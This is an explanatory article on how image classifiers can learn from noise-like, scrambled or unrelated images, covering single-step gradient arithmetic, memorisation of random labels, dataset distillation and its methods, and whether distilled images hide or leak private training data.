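# Why neural networks can learn from noise-like and unrelated images, and what this means for inspecting training data

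## What a training example does to a network

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of categories, such as the ten digits. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by working through examples. Each example pairs an image with a label, the answer the network should return for that image.

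Training images usually resemble the images that the finished network will have to classify. For example, a digit reader is usually trained on pictures of digits. But researchers have also trained networks to read digits using images that look like television static, and using pictures of unrelated things. This is much less surprising given the arithmetic of one training step, because no part of it involves what an image looks like to a person.

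### Pixels, scores and labels

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 high is a list of 784 brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Researchers tend to rescale these values before training. For example, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) divided every value by 255 and then subtracted the image's mean, which makes the darker pixels negative.

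For a task with ten classes, the network uses that list to compute ten raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

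Training also needs a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. With the three probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the label is the first class and 2.41 if it is the third. Squared loss, the squared difference between output and target, makes the algebra easier to follow. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and a small constant, the step size, sets how far. The change in the weights caused by one example and its label is the example's training signal.

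A hard label names one class, while a soft label spreads weight over several, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits, which is the predicted probabilities minus the label. If the network predicts 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a hard label for the first class gives a gradient of −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. The training step pushes the scores in the opposite direction, so the first goes up and the other two go down. The soft label gives 0.17, −0.06 and −0.11, so the same image pushes the first score down and the other two up. A soft label over ten classes has nine freely adjustable numbers, whereas a hard label is a single choice out of ten, so the labels alone can contain a good deal of information.

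A network's weights before training are called its initialisation, and programs usually set them at random. A network with random weights does no better than guessing. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks it studies had chance accuracy at this stage on both training and test images. Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of classes, if the classes are equally common. It is the baseline for test accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on images not used in training.

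Much of the work on this subject uses a handful of small public datasets.

| Dataset | What the images show | Format | Classes | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothes, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10% |
| KMNIST | cursive Japanese characters | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10% |
| EMNIST Letters | handwritten letters, capitals and small letters merged | 28 × 28, grey | 26 | about 4% |
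| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10% |

The datasets share MNIST's format by design. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced 70,000 images made from the retailer Zalando's product photographs, matching MNIST so closely that a program written for one dataset can run on the other once the download address is changed. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) introduced KMNIST, which also uses MNIST's format. A network built for digits will therefore accept a picture of a sandal, or a square of static, without alteration.

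The datasets differ a lot in difficulty, and a high score on MNIST is easy to get. Xiao and colleagues got 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST with a support vector machine, an older and simpler method than a deep network. Zhang and colleagues got only about 50% on CIFAR-10 with a plain network that had one hidden layer, and 86 to 89% with a larger network designed for images.

### One step on one image

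The simplest possible network is a linear model with a single output. It multiplies each pixel by its own weight and adds up the results. This sum is called the inner product of w, the list of weights, and x, the list of pixel values, and is written w·x. Suppose the model trains with squared loss on an image x whose label y is a number such as 1 or −1.

1. The loss is ½(w·x − y)². The half is there only to keep the next line tidy.
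2. The gradient of that loss with respect to the weights is (w·x − y) times x.
3. A step of size η replaces w with w − η(w·x − y)x.
4. If all the weights start at zero, then w·x is zero too, and the new weights are simply η·y·x.
5. The prediction on any new image x′ is therefore η·y·(x·x′).

After one step, the weights are a scaled copy of the training image. The step changes the output for a new image by the step size times the label times the inner product of the two images. Whether the training image shows a digit, a shoe or nothing at all affects this change only through the inner product.

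For example, suppose a training image has four pixels, x = (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.6), with label 1 and step size 0.5. The new weights are (0.45, 0.05, −0.2, 0.3). We can then test the model on two images it has never trained on. Arranged in a two-by-two square, (1, 0, 0, 1) is the diagonal running down to the right, and (0, 1, 1, 0) is the diagonal running down to the left. The model's prediction is 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75 for the first and 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 for the second. The training image looks like a grey smudge, but after one step on it, the sign of the prediction is enough to tell the two diagonals apart.

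The smudge worked by luck, because its first and last pixels happen to be brighter than its middle two and its label happens to be positive. With label −1, the same image would have produced −0.75 and 0.15, the reverse of the right answer if positive is supposed to mean the first diagonal. The result depended on whether the numbers in the image matched the label, and a person looking at the smudge could not tell whether they did.

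Zhang and colleagues point out that if a linear model starts from zero weights, every step adds some multiple of a training image, so the final weights are a weighted sum of training images however long training lasts. The prediction on a new image is then a weighted sum of the new image's inner products with the training images. This method works surprisingly well on real data. Using the same calculation with a table of similarities between all pairs of training images, they got a test error of 1.2% on MNIST without preprocessing the images.

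Images can be unreadable to people and still be just as useful for training a model. Applying one random rearrangement of the 784 pixel positions to every training and test image in MNIST makes them all look like static. But the inner product of any two images stays the same, because it sums over the same pairs of pixels in a different order, so a linear model that starts from zero ends up with exactly the same accuracy as before. Zhang and colleagues also trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 images scrambled in this way, and the networks still fitted their training data.

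### From a linear model to a deep network

A deep network is not linear in its weights, so the formula above cannot hold for it exactly. It does hold approximately for a small step. If f(x) is the network's output, one step with squared loss changes the output on a new image x′ by about

η · (y − f(x)) · K(x, x′).

Here K(x, x′) is again an inner product, but between the gradient of the output on x and the gradient of the output on x′. Each gradient lists how much the output would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. If the outputs on the two images depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large, and training on one image changes the output on the other. For a linear model, the gradient of the output is the image itself, so K is x·x′, as in the earlier formula.

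Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. (A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are.) They proved that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function and stays constant throughout training, which makes all of training about as easy to analyse as the linear case. In a network of ordinary size, the kernel depends on the random initialisation and changes with the weights. There, the formula is accurate for only one small step at a time, with an error that Ren puts at the order of the step size squared, and it may not predict the result of thousands of steps.

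Ren observes, with some surprise, that this similarity, measured by the kernel K, usually agrees with human perception. After training a network on MNIST, Ren took one deliberately large step on a picture of a 4. The probability of "4" rose on that picture and on a picture of a 9, but hardly changed on a picture of a 0, which looks less like a 4 than a 9 does. Ren also found clear links between digits that look nothing alike, such as 6 and 7. The agreement is a finding about networks and real digits. The formula doesn't require it, and K between a square of static and a handwritten 4 is in general not zero. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use the same kind of expansion to work out how a step on a noise image changes a network's prediction on a real digit.

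### Why random images with random labels teach nothing

Not every training set helps a network classify new images. Suppose the images are pure noise and a coin toss decides whether each label is 1 or −1. In the linear model, each example adds η·y·(x·x′) to the prediction on a new image x′. Since y is equally likely to be positive or negative, the average contribution is zero. A large number of such examples will still change the prediction, but whether they raise or lower it has nothing to do with what x′ shows.

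The network can still fit such data. Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained several standard networks on the result. Training accuracy was between 99.3% and 100%, while test accuracy was between 9.8% and 10.6%, which is chance level. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where the network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels and got 0.11% right on the test. The networks had memorised the pairs. Their capacity is enough to explain this. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n images of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, as they cropped it, that is about 102,000 weights, and their networks had between 1.2 and 1.8 million.

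They also replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise, with each pixel drawn independently from a bell curve, and the networks fitted that too. At first, the networks fitted the noise even faster than they fitted photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose labels are drawn independently of them. A network can memorize these training examples, but no method can achieve an accuracy on new data better than one over the number of classes.

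Wrong labels can still carry information, so the sign that a training set teaches nothing about a task is test accuracy at chance, rather than low accuracy. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained networks on MNIST with uninformative labels and with wrong ones. When labels were drawn uniformly from all ten classes, test accuracy was 10.1%, although the networks had memorised 86% of the incorrect labels. When every label was wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network can only score this far below chance if it has learned something about the digits. An always-wrong label rules out one class in ten, which provides about 4.6% of the information in a correct label, and the networks' predictions on test images retained most of that information.

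Random labels carry no information about the classes, but training on them still changes a network's weights in ways that depend on the images and can help or harm the network. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, show that the first layer aligns with the main directions in which the images vary. In some of their setups, a network first trained on random labels then learned a real task faster than a fresh one, and in others it learned more slowly. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found that in their very large networks, the internal representations learned from random labels contained less information than those of a network with random weights, and gave worse test error. These results do not really conflict, since the first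 concerns the speed of later training and the second the quality of the representations already learned.

When a network trains on static or unrelated pictures and then beats chance on a real task, the information that lets it do so has five possible sources.

- **Optimised pixels.** An optimiser can adjust the pixels of a few synthetic images until a network that trains on them does well on real data, a technique that researchers call dataset distillation.
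- **Optimised labels.** The images can stay exactly as they are while an optimiser adjusts only the soft labels that go with them.
- **A teacher's outputs.** A network that has already learned the task, the teacher, can supply the target outputs for any images at all, and a second network, the student, trains to match them.
- **Faint patterns in real images.** Ordinary photographs contain regularities that predict the label but are too slight for people to notice.
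- **The statistics of the noise.** Artificial noise can share some of the statistical structure of natural images, and training on it first can give a network a better starting point than random weights.

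## Images optimised to train a network

Dataset distillation adjusts the pixels of training images in the same way that ordinary training adjusts weights. Take a large real dataset D and a small budget of synthetic images, say ten. The aim is to find the ten images S that minimise

L(D, θ(S)),

where θ(S) is the list of weights that a network has after training on S alone, and L is that network's loss on the real data. One optimisation sits inside another. The inner one fits the weights to S, and the outer one changes S until the inner one produces a good network. The definition doesn't require the images in S to look like the images in D, or like anything else.

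Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced the method in *Dataset Distillation* (2018) and named it after network distillation, which trains a small network on a larger network's outputs. Dataset distillation shrinks the data instead of the network, and it doesn't need a trained network to start from. It also differs from selecting a core-set, a representative subset of the real images. Wang and colleagues think core-sets need many more images per class partly because they can contain only images already in the dataset.

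### The algorithm

In the simplest version, the network's starting weights θ₀ are known in advance.

1. Fill the synthetic images with random pixel values, give each one a fixed hard label, and pick a first value for the step size η.
2. Starting from θ₀, take one gradient step on the synthetic images. This gives new weights θ₁.
3. Measure the loss of the network with weights θ₁ on a batch of real images.
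4. Compute how that loss would change if each synthetic pixel changed slightly. The chain rule gives the answer by working backwards, from the loss to θ₁ and then through the training step to the pixels. Do the same for η.
5. Move the pixels and η a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Put the network back to θ₀ and repeat from step 2 with a new batch of real images.

The training step already contains a gradient, so working backwards through it means differentiating twice. For the linear model with zero starting weights, the calculation can easily be done by hand. One step on a synthetic image s with label 1 gives the weights ηs. The squared loss on a real image x with label y is then ½(η(s·x) − y)², and its gradient with respect to s is η(η(s·x) − y)x. Each round therefore adds a multiple of a real image to the synthetic one.

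Most of the results use several inner steps, each with its own batch of synthetic images and its own learned step size. The network can also repeat the whole sequence, with different step sizes on each pass. The order matters because the optimiser fits the images for the seventh step to the weights that the first six steps produce. A distilled dataset is therefore more like a script for one training run than a collection of pictures. Wang and colleagues found that spreading the same number of images over several steps worked far better than using them all in one. Extra passes also helped, though more slowly, and the number of images eventually limited the accuracy.

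### Known and random starting weights

When the starting weights were known, three gradient steps on ten optimised images raised a network's accuracy on MNIST from 12.9% to 93.8%, compared with about 99% for the same network after full training. On CIFAR-10, 100 optimised images raised a network's accuracy from 8.8% to 54.0%, compared with about 80% after full training.

These images did not work well in networks with other starting weights. To fix this, Wang and colleagues drew between 4 and 16 random sets of starting weights in every round and optimised the images for all of them together. They then tested the finished images on 200 new networks. The table gives the networks' test accuracies for 100 images, ten per class.

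| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, known starting weights | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| Distilled, random starting weights | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| Average image of each class, reused at every step | 77.1% | 22.3% |
| Cluster centres of the real images | 76.4% | 22.5% |
| Real images chosen at random | 68.6% | 21.3% |
| Full training set | about 99% | about 80% |

With random starting weights, the MNIST result was barely better than the result for the average image of each digit, and it varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar stored ones, did better without any neural network, scoring 92.2% from 100 cluster centres. On CIFAR-10 the same classifier scored 29.4%, so the distilled images had a real advantage there.

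The two kinds of distilled images also look different. Wang and colleagues write that images made for known starting weights "often look like random noise", because they encode information about both those weights and the dataset. Images made for random starting weights show recognisable features of their classes, such as the outline of a ship. Within that set, images for the early steps look noisier than those for later ones, perhaps because the early steps have to bring many different networks to a similar state.

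A linear model with four pixels shows why this happens. Suppose we want it to output 1 for the diagonal (1, 0, 0, 1) and −1 for the diagonal (0, 1, 1, 0). The weights (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) do this. Suppose the model starts from the random weights (0.3, −1.0, 1.1, 1.2). Subtracting these from the right weights gives the image (0.2, 0.5, −1.6, −0.7). Training on this image with label 1 and a step size of 0.2475 takes the model to the right weights in a single step. The image looks like neither diagonal because it mostly corrects for the random starting weights. A model that starts from zero and trains on the same image with the same label and step size outputs −0.12 and −0.27 for the two diagonals, far from the intended 1 and −1.

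Now suppose the starting weights are unknown, but each is equally likely to be positive or negative and all have the same spread. No single image can correct for every possible set of starting weights. The best image is then a multiple of (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), a bright diagonal on a dark background, which a person could read.

Images optimised to train a deep network can look more like noise. Ten MNIST-sized images have 7,840 adjustable pixels, and the optimiser only has to find one combination of pixel values that produces a good change in one known network. Very few such combinations would look like digits, and the loss doesn't favour the ones that do. Some of the noise may also be left over from the random pixels the optimiser started with.

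Wang and colleagues prove that in linear regression, reaching the best weights in a single step from any starting point requires at least as many synthetic images as there are pixels in each image, which is 784 for MNIST-sized images. In their example of a set that achieves this, each image is blank except for one bright pixel, and its label is the weight that pixel should have, up to a scale factor. All the information about the dataset is therefore in the labels.

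It is easier to optimise images for networks that have already trained on other data. With one distilled image per class, a network pre-trained on ImageNet reached 70.8% accuracy on PASCAL-VOC, another collection of photographs, compared with 75.6% after fine-tuning on the full dataset and 19.4% with one real image per class. The outer loss can also optimise for something other than accuracy, and the same paper uses it to attack trained classifiers.

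### Optimising the labels as well

The original algorithm keeps the labels fixed. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019), in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, treated each label as ten adjustable numbers and optimised them along with the pixels. With known starting weights, ten images gave 96.1% accuracy on MNIST, and 100 images gave 60.0% on CIFAR-10. With random starting weights, 100 images gave 82.8% on MNIST and 39.8% on CIFAR-10.

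Five images were enough to train a network to 91.6% accuracy on MNIST's ten digits, so some of the images must have taught it about more than one digit. The learned labels show how this can work. In the ten-image set, the label for the image assigned to 4 gives 2.63 for 4, 0.90 for 3, 0.87 for 9 and −0.72 for 6. A person can see why 4 would be linked to 9, but not why it would be linked about as strongly to 3. Sucholutsky and Schonlau also found that images optimised for known starting weights looked like noise, while those optimised for random starting weights showed much clearer patterns, especially on MNIST.

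### Accuracy since 2018

Results have improved a great deal since 2018. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) compares about 20 methods on CIFAR-10, using a small network that reaches 84.8% accuracy when trained on the full training set. With ten images per class, randomly chosen real images give 26.0% and the best distilled images give 71.8%. *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.9% with one image per class, 72.5% with ten and 78.1% with fifty. Ten images in total, one per class, now give higher accuracy than 100 did in 2018 when the starting weights were random, though the networks differ.

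Much of the gain comes from replacing the original objective with one that is easier to optimise. Some methods adjust the images until they produce the same gradients as real data. Others match the network's internal features or its trajectory, which is the series of weights it passes through during training. Tan and colleagues match an estimate of the final weights. Their images start as real photographs, become more realistic during optimisation and then become noisier, so fixing the starting weights is not the only cause of noise.

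The method now works on larger datasets. *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) reports distilling ImageNet in 80 minutes. The images also transfer between networks much better than the first ones did. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* reports 70.1% accuracy on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with the type of network used for distillation, and between 65.9% and 69.8% with three other types.

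### Unreadable images as a security measure

Most researchers saw the noise as a defect, and several proposed methods that give clearer images, but Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2020) saw it as an advantage in *SecDD*. They imagine someone who has to send confidential data to train a network in a remote place, over a channel that others can listen to. The sender distils the data for that particular network and transmits only the distilled images. An eavesdropper sees static, and can't train another network on it without knowing the target network's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers) and starting weights.

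In Sucholutsky and Schonlau's demonstration of SecDD, sets of ten noise-like images trained the target network to over 95% accuracy on MNIST. It isn't entirely clear whether the information in these sets was in both the images and the labels or only in the labels. SecDD extends a method that optimises both, but the paper describes the example images as fixed random noise, in which case only the labels were learned. They also propose sending images from an unrelated dataset with learned labels.

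The demonstration shows that the target network can learn from the images. The paper reports no attack, so it leaves open whether an attacker could learn from them too. Sucholutsky and Schonlau say they had "only conducted exploratory experiments".

An architecture is usually easier to guess than a strong password, although the argument for secrecy treats the two as alike. A strong password is chosen at random from a huge number of possibilities, whereas most people choose an architecture from a short list of popular ones. Programs usually generate the starting weights from a seed, a single whole number that is often small. An attacker can test each guess by training on ten images, which takes very little time, and then trying the network on a few real digits. More fundamentally, the sender has to know the target's exact starting weights to make the images. If the two sides can share those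 weights in secret, they can share an encryption key instead, and then the images don't need to be unreadable.

Later work suggests that the architecture used to make a distilled dataset can often be inferred from the dataset itself. In *Turning Black Box into White Box*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify both the architecture and the distillation method. They trained a standard network on the dataset, recorded its loss after each of 100 passes, and gave this curve to a classifier trained on thousands of similar curves. The classifier chose among 20 combinations of four architectures and five methods. In most cases it was right over 75% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

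The attack shows that images can reveal a good deal about the network used to make them, even when no one can read the images. However, it is not a direct attack on SecDD. The correct answer was always among the 20 candidates, the datasets had at least 100 images per class, and all five methods match training trajectories. The attack also doesn't recover starting weights.

### Whether distilled images protect private data

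SecDD also assumes that the images don't reveal the confidential data. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) made this claim for dataset distillation in general. It argued that if m synthetic images summarise n real ones, and n is much larger than m, any single real image has only a small effect on the trained network, on the order of m/n. It supported this with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular image was in the training data.

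Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found serious errors in this work. The original paper compared distillation with training on a random 1% of the data, and reported that attacks against the random subset had an advantage of 92.8% over guessing. But it measured this advantage only on the chosen 1% and an equal number of other images, while it measured distillation on the whole dataset. When both were measured on the whole dataset, the advantage was 1.6% against the random subset and 1.06%, plus or minus 1.20, against distillation, so there was no evidence that distillation protected privacy better than training on a random 1% of the data.

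The mathematical argument also had a problem, because in the simplified case that Dong and colleagues analysed, distillation only shifts the synthetic images so that their average matches the average of the real ones. If the synthetic images start as a random sample of real images, the averages already nearly match, so the method returns the private images almost unchanged. Carlini and colleagues also built two datasets that differed by a single image, and could tell from the trained networks, with 100% accuracy, which dataset had been distilled.

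How much leaks seems to depend mostly on the images that the optimiser starts from. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested four distillation methods on CIFAR-10 using deliberately mislabelled images, which networks memorise especially strongly. They measured how many of these images an attacker could identify while wrongly accusing only one non-member in 1,000. Guessing would identify 0.1%. For a method that matches internal features, the results were:

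| Starting images | Test accuracy | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| Private images | 84.3% | 18.02% |
| Random noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Images from another dataset | 75.0% | 0.18% |

When the synthetic images started from private ones, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of the mislabelled images used as starting points and on 0.16% of the rest. Starting from noise or from other images gave good protection in this test but considerably reduced accuracy.

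Looking at the images is a poor way to check for leaks. In one case, Zhao and Zhang found that the attack identified only 1.5% of members, although the finished images plainly resembled the private ones. They found the opposite problem in a related technique, where a generator makes images for a teacher to label. One generated image looked nothing like a certain private image, but the teacher's logits for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999. A student trained on such images can pick up what the teacher has memorised.

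Chen and colleagues report much worse leaks from recent methods. In one case, their attack identified 74.8% of members at the same rate of false accusations. However, the attack may have been partly telling two image collections apart, because the images they counted as members came from a fifth of CIFAR-10 that they had kept out of the distillation, while their additional images came from CINIC-10. They accept that the older methods, which don't match training trajectories, may leak less.

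The standard alternative is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one example changes the probabilities of the possible results only slightly. Developers usually achieve it by limiting each example's gradient and adding random noise during training. With weak privacy protection, Zhao and Zhang got 83.3% accuracy using this method, and their attack identified 0.40% of members. The best comparable distillation method, which started from another dataset, got 80.4% accuracy, and the attack identified 0.18% of members, but it took about 100 times as long.

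Distillation can also be designed to protect private data. *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes one method that leaves a fixed share of each image's pixels as random noise, and another that adds differential privacy to distillation. The untouched pixels make the images harder to read, but the remaining pixels still depend on the private data, and only differential privacy sets a limit on how much they can reveal.

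## How clear distilled images are and what they contain

A distilled image can be clear in three senses. A person may recognise what it shows, a network trained on ordinary photographs may put it in the right class, or an analyst may be able to tell what a new network will learn from it. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a picture can clearly show a labrador in the snow, yet a network trained on it may learn mostly about snow.

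### What the optimiser has to match

Most methods developed since the original algorithm optimise an easier objective than the trained network's loss, and the choice of objective affects how natural the images look.

Gradient matching concerns a single training step. For some set of weights, let g be the gradient of the loss on real images and h the gradient on synthetic images of the same classes. The optimiser changes the synthetic pixels to minimise

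1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖),

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In a linear model with squared loss, an image's gradient is a multiple of the image itself. The real gradient g is then a weighted sum of real images, and a single synthetic image can match it only by being proportional to that sum. The result may be blurry, but it is a blend of real images. A deep network gives the optimiser more freedom, because the gradients in its later layers depend on the pixels only through the network's internal features, and many different pixel patterns produce the same features.

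Distribution matching adjusts the synthetic images in each class so that their average features match those of the real images, rather than matching gradients. The features usually come from networks with random weights.

Trajectory matching covers many steps. Researchers first train networks on real data and save the weights at regular intervals. They then start a network from one of the saved points, θ₁, and train it for a few steps on the synthetic images, which gives weights θ̂. The target is θ₂, the weights that the real data had produced a fixed number of passes after θ₁. The loss is

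‖θ̂ − θ₂‖² / ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

The loss is 0 if training on the synthetic images leads to exactly the same weights as training on the real data, and 1 if the weights don't change at all. It depends only on the final weights, so it doesn't favour a natural picture over an unnatural one that has the same effect.

*Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior* (Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the three objectives on small sets of ImageNet classes, with one synthetic image per class. The researchers trained new networks on each set of images, using the network type from the distillation and four other types, and then measured their test accuracy. They also tried each objective with an image generator, which the next part explains. The table gives the results for ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, where chance accuracy is 10%.

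| Objective | What the optimiser adjusts | Same type of network | Four other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching | pixels | 41.8% | 24.1% |
| Trajectory matching | generator inputs | 38.7% | 30.4% |
| Gradient matching | pixels | 34.2% | 28.2% |
| Gradient matching | generator inputs | 35.4% | 31.0% |
| Distribution matching | pixels | 30.4% | 20.6% |
| Distribution matching | generator inputs | 32.2% | 21.9% |

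When the optimiser adjusted pixels directly, trajectory matching gave the highest accuracy on the network type used for distillation but lost the most accuracy on the other types. At high resolution, its images also broke down into high-frequency patterns, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute both problems partly to the optimiser's freedom to set each pixel separately.

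### Generators and cropped photographs

GLaD, a method for making distilled images, optimises the inputs of an image generator instead of pixels. The generator G is a network, trained on photographs, that turns a list of numbers z into an image that looks like a photograph. The synthetic images are G(z), and the chain rule carries the gradient back through G to z. Optimising the inputs to the generator's first layers kept the images realistic but restricted them too much to train networks well. Optimising the inputs to a middle layer worked best, giving images that were less realistic but still much more coherent than those made by optimising pixels.

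The generator raised accuracy on the other types of network in all 30 combinations of objective and dataset, though some of the gains were small. With trajectory matching, its clearer images lowered accuracy on eight of ten datasets, but only for the original type of network, which the noisier images had been made to fit.

Distilled images transferred better to other networks when they were made with a generator, even one with no knowledge of the classes. On ten classes that included spoonbills and hyenas, gradient matching gave 32.8% accuracy on other networks with raw pixels and 41.5% with a generator trained on ImageNet. A generator trained on human faces gave 40.2%, one trained on Pokémon gave 39.4%, and one with random weights gave 40.3%. An untrained generator contains no information about what a hyena looks like, so most of the gain must have come from limiting the kinds of pixel pattern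 the optimiser could produce rather than from making the images realistic.

*On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced RDED, which avoids the problem altogether by using real photographs instead of optimising pixels.

1. Take 300 random images from a class and crop several patches from each.
2. Give every patch to a network trained on the full dataset, and keep the patch from each image on which that network's loss is lowest.
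3. Keep the best of these patches for the class, and stitch them together in fours to make new images.
4. Use the trained network to give each patch in the new images a soft label.

Sun and colleagues' method, RDED, produces natural-looking images because it makes them from pieces of photographs. It took seven minutes to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a network trained on them reached 42% accuracy. SRe2L, the leading method at the time, optimises images against a trained classifier. It took six hours, and its images gave 21% accuracy. With other types of network, RDED's images gave accuracies of 34.4% and 42.8%, compared with 19.7% and 25.2% for SRe2L's.

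On very small sets, real patches did much worse than optimised images. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, RDED, which uses real patches, reached 23.5% accuracy, while trajectory matching, which optimises its images, reached 46.3%. With 50 images per class, the scores were closer, at 68.4% and 71.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, RDED did better with ten images per class, scoring 39.6% against 23.2%. Restricting images to what a camera could have recorded lowers accuracy a lot when a single image has to stand for thousands, but the loss shrinks as the number of images grows.

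### Images for networks that already have good features

Developers now build many image classifiers by taking a large self-supervised network, which has learned useful features from unlabeled images, and training only a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on top of it. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) distilled images for training linear probes with a simple form of gradient matching. They kept the large network fixed, and at each step they drew a random linear classifier, computed its gradients on real and synthetic images, and adjusted the synthetic pixels to align the two gradients.

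Gradient matching alone gave images that were overfitted to one model. Three additions changed this:

- **Augmentation.** At each step, the method makes several copies of every synthetic image and randomly crops, flips and adds noise to them. The copies together have to produce the right gradient, so a pattern that works only at one exact position is of little use.
- **A multi-scale pyramid.** The method stores each image as a stack of layers, from a single pixel up to 256 × 256, and enlarges and adds them to make the picture. Optimisation starts with the coarsest layers and adds finer ones later.
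- **Colour decorrelation.** A fixed transformation of the colour channels reduces unnatural colours.

They removed each addition in turn, using one image per class on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows accuracies averaged over four self-supervised models.

| Version | Same model | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| Without colour decorrelation | 86.5% | 76.4% |
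| Without the pyramid | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Without augmentation | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| Full real dataset | 92.8% | 92.8% |

Without augmentation, the images were little more than blobs of colour. Without the pyramid, they filled with high-frequency patterns, and scores fell by only 1.5 points for the model used to make the images but by 10.7 for the other models. With the pyramid, large shapes form first during optimisation because a change to a coarse layer alters a whole region of the image at once. The finest layer could still produce the high-frequency patterns by itself.

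The finished images look very realistic and are also good training data, even with only one per class. On the full ImageNet, a linear probe on DINO-v2 reached 75.0% accuracy when trained on one image per class made with the same model, compared with 83.0% for all 1.3 million real images and 50.3% for one random photograph per class. On three other models, the same images gave between 54.1% and 65.4%. However, the images have to teach only the last layer, because the network already has most of the knowledge it needs.

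### Whether serving many networks makes images clearer

An image that has to train many different networks can't rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. This suggests that distilled images should become clearer when they have to train a wider range of networks. Wang and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis, since the images they distilled for random starting weights were more recognisable than those for known weights. In GLaD and in the work on self-supervised models, clearer images also transferred better to other networks.

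However, the hypothesis predicts that demanding transfer will make images clearer, whereas the last two methods imposed clarity and got better transfer. Comparing methods that optimise images against one network with methods that use several is a better test. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for this comparison on ImageNet. The paper's own method computes the features of the synthetic images in one pre-trained network, then pulls them towards the features of real images in the same class and pushes them away from those of other synthetic images. It has no classification objective. Starting from random noise, it produces clear and varied pictures.

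They also measured coverage, the share of real test images that have a synthetic image about as close as their fifth-nearest real neighbour. A separate trained network determines the distances. A set of noise-like images would score badly, though coverage doesn't test whether people recognise the images. The figures below are for ten images per class with hard labels.

| Method | Starting images | Networks used | Coverage | Test accuracy |
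|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-VBSM | noise | several | 5.7% | 11.7% |
| SRe2L | noise | one | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Drifting, DINOv3 features | noise | one | 77.0% | 21.3% |
| Drifting, MoCo-v3 features | noise | one | 61.2% | 27.0% |
| FADRM | real patches | one | 28.5% | 18.7% |
| FADRM+ | real patches | several | 32.1% | 20.5% |

Using several networks is neither necessary nor sufficient for good images. G-VBSM uses several and has the lowest coverage in the table. FADRM and FADRM+ offer a fairer comparison because they are versions of the same method, and there using several networks helped a little.

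Augmentation had a far larger effect. When Cazenavette and colleagues removed it from drifting, coverage fell from 77.0% to 1.0% and accuracy from 21.3% to 0.2%. Requiring an image to work in many views seems to improve clarity more than requiring it to work for many networks, perhaps because similarly designed networks can be susceptible to the same odd patterns.

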